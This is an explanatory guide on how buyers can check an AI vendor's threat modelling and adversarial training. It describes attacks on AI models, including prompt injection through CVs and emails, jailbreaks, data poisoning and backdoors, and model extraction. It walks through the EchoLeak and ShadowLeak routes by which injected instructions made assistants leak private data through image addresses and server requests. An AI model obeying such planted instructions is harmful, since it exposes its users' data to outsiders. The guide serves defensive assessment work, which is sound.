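# How to Assess Whether an AI Vendor Does Threat Modelling and Adversarial Training

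## Attacks on AI systems, types of vendor and types of evidence

An AI vendor security assessment examines how well an AI product withstands people who try to deceive or misuse it. The buyer, meaning the organisation that will use the product and any auditor acting for it, carries out the assessment as part of its supplier checks. Much of the assessment concerns the vendor's threat model and adversarial training. A threat model is a written analysis of what an attacker could want, reach and do in a given system, and of what the vendor does about it. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it so that it resists similar attacks later.

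Here, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Some models sort or predict, like spam filters and fraud detectors. Others generate text or images, like the large language models behind chatbots. Attackers can exploit the learned behaviour of both kinds, and these attacks distinguish AI security from the rest of computer security.

### The main attacks

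An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes researchers who defeated a sign-recognition system by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Criminals use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that US state agencies relied on, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector found that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used no mathematics. A vendor that tests only against the sophisticated attacks in the research literature may therefore miss the ones its customers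 will face.

Prompt injection affects models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts instructions into text or other content that the model reads, and they make it act against its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the product. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions where the model will read them, and doesn't need access to the product. The victim is often the user, who did nothing unusual. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line of text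 in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring tool to approve it for interview. Similarly, a stranger's message could make an assistant that reads email forward private mail.

In a jailbreak, a user gets round a developer's restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions that a chatbot ought to refuse. In one such attack, researchers disguised a forbidden term typographically, and a chatbot that blocked the plain English word gave the harmful information. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks and direct prompt injection together as attacks by the primary user, and vendors often use the two terms loosely. The difference matters to a buyer because a jailbreak mostly produces text that the product should not have produced, while an injection can reach the buyer's own data and tools. It is therefore worth asking a vendor which of the two its tests cover.

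Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, let it learn from its conversations, and withdrew it in less than 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes the wrong behaviour only when it appears in the input, so the model still does well in every normal test. Attackers can poison data without breaking into any system. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can change what the next developer downloads.

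In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a substitute. The attacker generally can't make an exact copy, but a substitute that performs about as well is enough for a competitor's purposes or for practising attacks. Researchers trained an imitation of an email protection system from the security company Proofpoint, used it to learn what would get through, and then got past the real system.

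The last of the common attacks exposes training data. Models memorise some of what they learn from, and a persistent attacker can recover parts of it. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a language model a single sentence and letting it continue. Sometimes just knowing that a record was in the training data reveals private information. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who establishes that a certain person's file was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

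### Why patches, firewalls and ordinary reviews fall short

A patch replaces faulty code, which does not work for prompt injection. David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the field to the database separately so that it never confuses the two. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

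The other attacks can't be fixed by replacing a faulty line of code either, because the weakness lies in what the model has learned. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods have no security proofs like those available for some cryptographic methods. Defences against these attacks are mostly empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and then somebody finds a way round them. One research team tried to break 13 published defences against adversarial examples and succeeded every time.

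Firewalls and similar filters look for recognisably bad traffic, but there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction, and each query in a model extraction attack may look like normal customer use. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. The same advice applies to AI vendors generally. A believable answer from a vendor covers how far it has lowered the risk and which actions the product still cannot take, even when an attack succeeds.

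A vendor can therefore pass an ordinary security review without having done any threat modelling or adversarial training. Such a review typically covers controls such as access control, encryption and patching. Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool has all of these in place. The candidate is allowed to upload a CV, and does so over an encrypted connection to a patched server. A virus scanner finds nothing, because the file contains no virus. The model then reads the hidden sentence and recommends an interview, even though every control worked as intended.

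OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, lists conventional controls, such as those in the information security standard ISO 27001, separately from those that data scientists must apply, such as adversarial training. A vendor's ISO 27001 certificate therefore gives a buyer evidence only about the conventional controls. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes the view that older cybersecurity practice alone cannot fully deal with the threats to advanced AI systems.

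A vendor still needs to pass the ordinary security review, whatever its AI work is like. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries including the United States and Japan, states that existing security considerations for software and data continue to apply to AI. Its examples include model files containing malicious code that runs on the machine of whoever loads them. Weak access control also makes poisoning and theft easier.

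### Three types of vendor

What a buyer can reasonably ask depends on what the vendor controls. A model developer trains the underlying model. Developers include the few companies behind the best-known language models and many small firms that train their own models to detect fraud or read X-rays. A developer chooses the training data and can change the model's behaviour by retraining it.

A second type of vendor fine-tunes a model that another company trained, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. Industry frameworks tend to group this vendor with developers. CoSAI does so where the vendor significantly modifies a model for distribution, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover anyone who develops, trains and distributes fine-tuned models. For an assessment, it is better to treat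 the two separately, because the fine-tuning vendor may not know the original model's history. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in a model can survive later fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer's test results for the original model are therefore weak evidence about the fine-tuned one, and the vendor needs its own.

The application vendor builds a product on a model that another company developed, and usually reaches that model through an API, a connection over which the product sends text and receives answers. It cannot normally retrain the model. (Some developers do offer fine-tuning through their API, and an application vendor that uses it takes on the duties of a fine-tuning vendor as well.)

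These vendors divide four kinds of work according to who controls the model and who controls the product around it. Two of the four are input validation, which checks content before it reaches the model, and permission limits, which restrict the data and functions that the product can use.

| Work | Model developer | Fine-tuning vendor | Application vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Yes, for the model and its training | Yes, for the added data and the changed model | Yes, for the product and everything connected to it |
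| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, within its own round of training | Usually not |
| Input validation | Yes, where it runs the model for others | Yes, where it runs the model for others | Yes, for everything the product takes in |
| Permission limits | Only in products and tools it runs itself | Only in products and tools it runs itself | Yes, together with the buyer |

CoSAI illustrates this division of responsibility with an example in which an attacker uses prompt injection on a customer service chatbot to extract personal data from a connected database. The model developer is responsible for how susceptible the model was and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate. The application vendor is responsible for input validation and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.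 The buyer is also partly responsible because it decided which data the chatbot could use. CoSAI observes that without such a division, the parties tend to blame each other.

The question "do you do adversarial training?" is therefore partly one for the model's developer, and a no from an application vendor is often accurate. The useful follow-up is which model and version the product runs on, and what the vendor knows about that model's resistance to attack. OWASP says an organisation that uses a model without modifying it should still consider the risks from its training and get assurance about them from the provider. In practice, this assurance often comes from the system card, the developer's public report on how it tested the model and what it found. A yes from an application vendor also needs a follow-up, since the vendor may have trained only a detector, a separate program that labels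 inputs or outputs as attacks and blocks them.

Dividing vendors into three types is a simplification. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides 247 control objectives among five supply-chain roles, including the customer, according to the alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 has its own stakeholder roles. One company can also fill several roles. For example, when a model developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the buyer puts the questions for both roles to that vendor.

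### Five types of evidence

Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool says it tests for prompt injection. It can support this claim in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. Evidence is stronger when it is harder to produce without doing the testing, and when the buyer has more say in what gets tested.

1. A statement. The vendor writes the sentence on its website or ticks a box in a questionnaire. This takes a minute, and the sentence is as true of a company that once tried three attacks as of one that tests every release. It gains some force in a contract, where a false statement can have consequences.

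2. A policy document. The vendor's development policy contains a rule that a certain team must test for prompt injection before each release. The buyer now knows that somebody thought about the matter and who is responsible. Whether the team has ever run the test remains open, and the policy may be a template that the vendor bought.

3. A working record. This is something that comes out of doing the work, in this case the log of the tests before the last release. It gives the date, the versions of product and model, the test CVs, and how often the model obeyed the hidden text. With it come the tickets that engineers opened for the failures and the results of the retest. Such records can be forged, but to forge them so that dates, names and version numbers all agree is nearly as laborious as testing. A log with some failures in it is more convincing than a spotless one, given how hard these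 attacks are to prevent. The weakness is that the vendor selects the log and chose the attacks.

4. A demonstration. The vendor runs its tests while the buyer watches, on the version that the buyer will receive, and preferably with a few CVs that the buyer has prepared. That settles whether the test exists and works today. It settles less about the product, because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and a handful of passes may be luck.

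5. An independent test. People whom the vendor does not control attack the product with methods of their own choosing and give the buyer their findings, failures included. The vendor can no longer steer the result by picking easy attacks, provided that it did not also set the limits of the test.

This order holds only when the evidence is of similar quality. An outside firm that spends two hours on a demonstration account will learn less than the vendor's own engineers did in a year of carefully logged testing. The types of evidence also cover different periods. Vassilev and colleagues note that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. An independent test of the March version is weak evidence about the September version, whereas logs from several releases can show that the vendor tests regularly, so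 it is worth asking for both.

"Independent" has no fixed meaning here yet either. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted placed protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems among the ten most important things the field still has to develop. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work for a company that sells such audits. But the gap still matters to buyers, because two reports with the same title can describe very different amounts of work. A buyer therefore has to check what the testers attacked, for how long, and who set the limits.

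## Checking the vendor's threat model

A buyer can judge a threat model much better after seeing how engineers make one. Teams follow various methods, including STRIDE and PASTA, but the work largely consists of seven steps. The example here is an assistant that reads a company's email, answers employees' questions about it and can send messages for them. An application vendor sells the assistant, which runs on another company's language model.

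### Seven steps, worked through for an email assistant

1. Draw the data flows. The engineers draw every part of the system, with an arrow wherever data passes from one part to another. Incoming email goes from the mail server to the vendor's program. When an employee asks a question, the program picks out relevant emails and sends them to the model, along with the question and the vendor's standing instructions. The model returns an answer, which the employee's browser displays, or a command to send a message, which the program passes to the mail server.

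2. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, misuse or damage. Here they include the contents of the mailboxes, the ability to send email in an employee's name, and the service itself, which an attacker may simply want to put out of action.

3. Mark where untrusted content enters. An outsider can write the text of an incoming email, and also its subject line, its attachments and any calendar invitation that comes with it. The mark has to follow the text through the drawing. Once the program puts an outsider's email into the same request as the employee's question, the model has no dependable way to keep the two apart. The programmer Simon Willison gives a quick way to read such a drawing. Willison (2025) warns of any system that combines private data, content from outsiders and a way to get data out. The email assistant has all three.

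4. Name the attackers, with their goals and access. In the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute, NIST (2025) sorts the goals into four groups: disrupting the service, making it give wrong results, obtaining private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. Access varies a great deal. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can develop attacks in private, which anyone can do if the model's developer has published them. An attacker who can send queries and see scores, such as the probability of each word in the answer, can tell whether an attempt came close. One who sees only the answers, like an ordinary user of the assistant, learns less from each attempt. The weakest attacker controls a single document that the model will read, in this case one email, and sees no answer at all. But almost anybody can send an email, and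 an outsider may be able to practise on a trial account first.

5. List the attacks. For each attacker and each marked arrow, the engineers work out what could happen to which asset. Someone who can only send an email might get the assistant to forward private messages, to ask a colleague for a payment in the employee's name, or to report falsely that a manager has approved an invoice. The engineers also estimate how likely and how severe each attack is, which depends on the product's use. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body, rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low one for a chatbot that summarises internal documents.

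6. Choose controls. Every attack on the list gets at least one control, or a decision to do without.

7. Record the remaining risk, with the name of the person who accepted it. OWASP includes the same step in the risk analysis that it recommends, and follows it with continuous reassessment.

An assessor can now trace one attack through the drawing. An outsider sends a sales manager an ordinary-looking enquiry that also contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The spam filter lets it through because it carries no virus or suspicious link. The next morning, the manager asks the assistant to summarise the night's email. The program fetches the new messages and includes the enquiry in its request to the model. The model follows the hidden instructions and returns a command to send the company's price list to an outside address. The program passes the command to the mail server, which accepts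 it because the manager's account has permission to send email, and the manager sees a normal summary.

In the vendor's threat model, the row for this attack might look like this:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden instructions in an incoming email make the assistant send company data to an outsider |
| Attacker and access | Anyone who can email an employee; sees none of the assistant's answers |
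| Way in | Text and attachments of incoming email |
| Asset | Everything in the employee's mailbox |
| Way out | The assistant's send function |
| Likelihood and severity | High; high |
| Controls | A detector checks incoming email. The program holds every message to an outside address until the employee has seen the recipient and the text and approved them |
| Test | Emails with hidden instructions, before every release, once with the detector on and once with it off |
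| Remaining risk | The detector will miss some attacks. Employees may approve without reading. Messages to colleagues go out without approval |
| Accepted by, date, version | Head of engineering, 14 September 2026, version 3.2 |

The approval step still works when the detector fails, and the test with the detector off checks this. The entry on remaining risk is probably the most useful to a buyer because it shows that a hidden instruction could still produce a false payment request from the sales manager to the accounts department. The buyer can then, for instance, tell accounts staff to confirm such requests by phone.

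What the drawing should cover depends on the vendor. A company that trains its own model has to include the training. For a fraud detector, ETSI's guide recommends covering the development environment as well as the live system, because an attacker may poison the data or tamper with the model before anyone uses it. The vendor of the email assistant can't see how the model's developer trained it. Its drawing should show the model as a part that someone else supplies, and the vendor should use the developer's published list of weaknesses to help fill in the rows.

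### Would a threat model have caught EchoLeak?

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, documents and chats to answer employees' questions. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Microsoft and Aim Labs made it public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer attacked through the flaw.

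*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim Labs, describes the fairly simple route the data took. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search placed the attacker's email in the model's input beside internal material. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested that address and sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

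The price-list row would not have covered this attack, because its way out is the send function. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. Displaying the answer sent the data out. The row that covers EchoLeak has the same threat, attacker and way in, but its way out is "any outside address that the browser or the vendor's servers contact while preparing or showing an answer".

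The seven steps would probably have led an engineer to write that row even without hindsight, if the drawing was detailed enough. The first step calls for an arrow wherever data moves, and web engineers know that browsers fetch images. If the drawing had ended at a box marked "answer shown to user", the steps would not have led the engineer to that row.

Microsoft's engineers had evidently foreseen much of the route, because they had placed three safeguards along it. A detector looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited the sites from which images could come. The attack got past all three, and it passed the browser rule because one of the permitted sites, a Microsoft service, would fetch outside addresses on request. The public accounts don't include Microsoft's own threat model, which may have contained a row for this attack.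 If it did, the weakness was in the last columns. With an entry there such as "some permitted sites may pass requests on to other sites", somebody would have known to test each site on the list.

Reddy and Gujral favour the more basic control of keeping email from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal matters. They acknowledge that this may cause the assistant to miss relevant information. Their case study relies on public material and includes no experiments, so their comparison of controls rests on reasoning alone. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks and had a reason to stress this, but if the claim is right, customers depended entirely on the quality of Microsoft's analysis and testing.

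A later flaw, ShadowLeak, shows why the row needs to mention the vendor's servers. It affected ChatGPT Deep Research, a research assistant that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. A hidden instruction in an email again caused private data to be sent to an attacker's address, and the researchers who found the flaw reported success in every one of their repeated tests. This time the request came from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a company watching its own browsers and computers might therefore have seen nothing. A buyer can ask any vendor of an assistant to point out on the drawing every place where data can leave, including those on the vendor's side.

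### Attack catalogues and their versions

Most vendors start their list of attacks from one or more public catalogues, of which three are especially common.

MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a database of how attackers target AI systems. It lists tactics (the attacker's aim at each stage), the techniques used for each tactic, countermeasures and real cases. It grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), to 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and greatly expanded its coverage of agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves. An email assistant vendor that worked from an early 2025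 version will have missed many of the techniques most relevant to its product. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, so engineers can see whether it has worked only in research, which helps them estimate likelihood.

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, describes attackers more carefully than the other two. It classifies each attack by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or once the model is in use. It is a good source for the fourth step but a weaker one for recent incidents, because NIST revises it only occasionally and doesn't present it as exhaustive.

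The OWASP AI Exchange runs to more than 200 pages and covers threats during development, threats through use of the model, and attacks on the running system. It has separate overviews for organisations that train or fine-tune a generative model and for those that use one as it is, so an application vendor and a model developer should start from different lists. Contributors update the Exchange continuously and it has no edition number, so a vendor that used it should have noted the date. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* sets out the current contents, which include a part on threat modelling.

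Buyers will also come across OWASP's much shorter Top 10 for LLM applications, which ranks the main risks for products built on language models. A new edition (OWASP, 2026) updates the rankings and widens the coverage, so a threat model that is still based on the 2025 list needs a review. OWASP describes the Top 10 as deliberately incomplete.

Catalogues are useful because they remind engineers of attacks they would otherwise forget and give everyone the same names for them. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a technology consultancy's assessment, warns that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking. But copying the catalogue can also become box-ticking. Some vendors may hand over a table that lists every ATLAS technique and marks each one "mitigated". Such a table leaves out data flows, assets and attackers, so readers can't tell which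 attacks could reach the product or what they would do there.

EchoLeak illustrates the difference. Every recent catalogue of attacks on language models includes prompt injection, and a vendor could have copied that entry without considering that a browser loads images. Ravia similarly argued that "prompt injection" is too broad a label for an attack in which an outsider's email reaches a company's internal data.

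A buyer can test whether a threat model was copied by replacing the product's name with that of a very different product, such as a recipe chatbot. If the document would be just as accurate, it is a general list of attacks, not an analysis of the product. An email assistant's threat model, for example, should cover incoming messages and the send function in detail, and briefly explain why some well-known attacks hardly apply.

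### What the ETSI standard requires

The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), provides an external benchmark for checking a vendor's threat model. Provisions 5.1.3-1 to 5.1.3-4 cover threat modelling. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor can leave out a "should" provision and still claim to meet the standard.

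| Provision | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Review and update the threat model regularly, and cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Carry out threat modelling for risks that arise when somebody adds or changes a setting | |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Manage the risks of model functions that the product doesn't need | |
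| 5.1.3-1.3 | Apply controls to the risks found, considering cost and risk tolerance | |
| 5.1.3-2 | Tell operators about threats that the developer cannot resolve; operators tell end-users | Describe the risks, the possible impact and the recommended action |
| 5.1.3-3 | | Obtain assurance from outside parties responsible for AI risks |
| 5.1.3-4 | | Monitor and review the infrastructure continuously |

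ETSI uses "developer" more broadly than usual, to mean anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so the term covers both the vendor of the email assistant and the company that trained the model. An operator is whoever deploys and maintains the system, which may be the vendor or the buyer. A buyer that acts as operator also has the duty to inform its own staff.

The standard requires vendors to analyse threats but only recommends that they cover AI-specific attacks. On a literal reading, a vendor could meet provision 5.1.3-1 by analysing only stolen passwords and unpatched servers. The three AI-specific attacks the provision names all concern training data. They include model inversion, which works back from a model's outputs to the data behind them, and membership inference, which finds out whether a particular record was in that data. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection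 in its introduction, but not in this list. A buyer of an email assistant should therefore ask about prompt injection by name, even if the vendor says it follows the standard.

Under the rule on settings, a vendor that lets the assistant read attachments for the first time, or switches off the approval step for certain recipients, has to carry out threat modelling for that change. ETSI's guide applies the rule even to small adjustments, such as a new threshold in a fraud detector. The guide also covers functions that the product doesn't need. Its example is a chatbot that handles only text but runs on a model that can also read images. The vendor should work out what an attacker could do by giving the model images, and disable or restrict the function where possible.

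Provision 5.1.3-2 is the most useful of them to a buyer, because it entitles the buyer to be told which threats the vendor has been unable to resolve and what it advises customers to do about them. ETSI's guide gives the example of a document summariser that may remain open to indirect prompt injection. Once its operators know this, they can add their own checks on incoming PDF files. The National Cyber Security Centre's view is that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, so a vendor whose product reads outside text and who reports no unresolved threats has either overlooked prompt injection or decided not to mention it. ETSI also acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after the controls are in place.

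### Four tests of authenticity

A threat model can include all seven steps and meet every provision on paper even if a consultant wrote it recently to help close the sale. A language model can now produce a plausible one from a product's marketing pages in a few minutes, so a polished document proves little. Four checks help establish whether the vendor used the threat model when building the product.

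The quickest check is to look at the threat model's date, author and product version. The buyer compares these with the product's release history and asks for earlier revisions. A threat model that the vendor uses tends to have several revisions, often by different people and with some untidy comments. If the only version dates from the week after the buyer asked for it, the analysis may still be correct, but it can't have influenced the design.

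A more demanding check follows one threat from start to finish. The buyer picks a row, and the vendor shows the control in the product, the test of that control, and a ticket for something the test found. Suppose the buyer picks the price-list row. The vendor demonstrates the approval step, then opens the test log for version 3.1. In one test, the hidden instructions came in a calendar invitation, and the assistant sent the message without asking for approval. A ticket from the same day describes the fault, an engineer's code change refers to the ticket, and the log for version 3.2 contains a successful retest. Sometimes the records end early for a good reason, such as when a control has never failed and so has no ticket. The buyer can then try another row, but the vendor should not choose it, since any vendor will have one example that looks good.

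A buyer can also ask which feature the vendor added most recently and how the threat model changed as a result. When the email assistant gained the ability to read calendars, strangers could attack it through invitations, so the vendor should have added a row to the threat model before the release. Reddy and Gujral recommend treating each new feature or data source as a new target for attack and testing it before and after release. ETSI also recommends keeping a log of changes to the standing instructions and other settings, which a buyer can compare with the threat model's revision dates. News of vulnerabilities in other products should prompt revisions too. The vendor of any assistant that reads email or documents should be able to tell a buyer what it checked in its own product after EchoLeak became public.

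The last check is a live walk-through, in which an engineer who worked on the product follows an email through the drawing while the buyer asks questions. What happens if the hidden text is in an attachment? Which outside addresses can the browser contact while it shows an answer? Which of the remaining risks would the engineer fix next? People who have done the analysis usually know its awkward exceptions, and they will sometimes admit that they need to look something up. The buyer can be misled by fluent improvisation or by nerves that make good work sound poor, so it is best to combine the walk-through with a chain of records.

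None of these checks requires an elaborate document. ETSI's guide advises larger organisations to make a completed threat model a condition of deployment. It describes such formal approval as unsuitable for small organisations and suggests reusable templates and free drawing tools instead. A vendor with ten employees may have a two-page table and a photograph of a whiteboard. If both are dated and match the product, they are better evidence than a long report that nobody has opened since it was written.

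### When the vendor says the threat model is confidential

Many vendors will object to sharing a threat model because it lists weaknesses, and a leaked copy would help attackers. Secrecy can protect customers, as it did when Aim Labs and Microsoft kept EchoLeak private for about five months, until after it was fixed. But the risk of a leak only justifies restricting who sees the details, and there are two common ways to do that.

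In a supervised viewing, the buyer reads the threat model on the vendor's screen or at its premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and keeps no copy. The buyer can see the whole document but has little time to study it and nothing to show an auditor later. The buyer should note which rows it examined and ask the vendor to confirm the list in writing.

A redacted copy gives the buyer time to study the threat model but shows less of it. The vendor can reasonably black out flaws it hasn't fixed, the exact settings of its detectors, the wording of its test attacks and the names of internal servers. The drawing, the threats, the types of control, the revision dates and a general description of the remaining risks should stay legible, since an attacker gains little from them and the buyer can't assess the product without them. The drawback is that the vendor decides what to hide. A buyer can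 reduce this problem by studying the redacted copy and then asking to view a few of the blacked-out rows under supervision.

ETSI's standard supports the buyer by requiring developers to document their system design and keep an audit trail. It also recommends that they make the documentation available to operators and share their test findings, but a vendor can decline to do either and still meet the standard. Provision 5.1.3-2 does require the vendor to disclose unresolved threats to operators, and operators to pass this information on to end-users. An application vendor may also hold documents from the model's developer that its contract forbids it to share, but it can still show its own drawing and rows, which cover the part of the product it built.

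## How adversarial training works and what records it leaves

A vendor's threat model may list adversarial training among its controls. A buyer who knows how such training works can tell which files it must have produced and ask for them. The method took its standard form in research on image recognition, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed it as a single formula. The techniques have changed since, but the formula still describes the aim.

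### The formula and a small example

In ordinary training, engineers look for parameters that make a model's average error small. In adversarial training, they look for parameters that keep the error small even when an attacker changes every input in the most harmful way available:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
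- x is an input, such as a photo, and y is the correct answer for it. D is the source of these pairs, and E means the average over them.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one.

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, which finds the change to each input that increases the loss most while the model stays fixed. The minimum outside represents training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses small.

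Suppose a fraud detector uses two features, how unusual a payment's amount is and how long the customer has had the account, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the features by its weights, 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and flags the payment as fraud if the score is positive. A fraudulent payment with features (0.5, 0.3) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the detector catches it.

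Now suppose the fraudster can change each feature by up to 0.3, by choosing a less unusual amount and using an older stolen account. Changing the amount lowers the score by 0.6, and using an older account lowers it by another 0.3. The score falls by 0.9 to −0.2, and the payment goes through.

With weights of 2 and 0, the same payment scores 1.0. The fraudster can still lower the score by 0.6 by changing the amount, but using an older account no longer helps. The score can't fall below 0.4, so the detector catches the payment whatever the fraudster does within those limits. Adversarial training pushes a model towards weights like these.

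The drawback is that the detector no longer uses the age of the account. An honest payment by a long-standing customer might have the features (0.2, 0.6). With weights of 2 and −1 it scores −0.2 and goes through, but with weights of 2 and 0 it scores 0.4 and the detector wrongly blocks it. The disguised fraud has the same features, so no detector that uses only these two numbers could get both payments right. Somebody at the vendor has to decide which mistake is worse, and a buyer can ask who decided and why.

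With two features, anyone can find the worst change by hand. For photos, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a search that repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here, x with a superscript is the altered input after that many steps. The gradient, ∇, shows for each feature whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The function sgn keeps only that direction, and α is the step size. If a step goes beyond the allowed changes, Π moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. In the fraud example, with steps of 0.2, the search moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5), where the score is 0.1. The next step would reach (0.1, 0.7), which is too far from the start, so Π moves the input back to (0.2, 0.6), where the score is −0.2. During training, the computer runs this search on each batch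 of examples and then adjusts the parameters using the altered inputs.

Adversarial training also makes real networks less accurate on unaltered inputs. On a standard set of small colour photos, a network classified 95.2% correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, a network of the same design classified 87.3% correctly, and only 45.8% when the photos were altered by the strongest attack tested. Those figures are now out of date, but the same experiments revealed two weaknesses that buyers should still know about. Some networks were trained only against a quick attack that takes a single large step, and they had no resistance to the repeated search. A network for handwritten digits withstood changes up to the size used in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

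The choice of S therefore matters as much as the training itself, and it should come from the threat model. A vendor that trained its phishing detector only against tiny pixel changes hasn't prepared it for real attackers, who crop and blur images.

### The loop for language models

The aim of the formula carries over to language models, but the search does not. An outsider can write anything at all in an email, so S has no natural limit, and nobody can move a word a fifth of the way towards another word. Developers therefore generally use a second language model to find the attacks. For an email assistant, the work goes round in a loop:

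1. An attacker model writes emails with hidden instructions, for example to forward a price list, and a program places them in simulated mailboxes.
2. The assistant's model handles an ordinary request in each mailbox. A scoring program records whether it obeyed the hidden text, and the attacker model uses the result to improve its next attempt.
3. The developer trains the assistant's model on the attacks that worked. The training data pairs each attack with the response the model should have given, which is usually its response to the same mailbox without the hidden text.
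4. The developer runs the attacker model again, this time on the retrained model. It has to look for new attacks, because the model has just learned to resist the old ones.
5. The developer checks the model's normal work, including its handling of harmless emails that happen to contain instructions. Then the loop starts again.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind and shows how much work it takes. The training set had 19,157 examples. In each of 30 rounds per example, the attacker model wrote eight candidate attacks, a judge model scored them, and the attacker model built on the best one. That comes to 240 attempts per example and about 4.6 million in total. Training one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. A vendor that has done something similar will have very large logs and a large computing bill.

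### Published accounts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most informative account from a large developer is still Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which explains how the company prepared Gemini 2.5. The team first generated many realistic conversations in which the model used tools such as email and held private information. They then ran automated attacks to produce thousands of injections that made the model give the information away. For each successful attack, they generated a safe response by adding a warning to the model's input and keeping only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. The team trained Gemini on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and gets a reward for good results.

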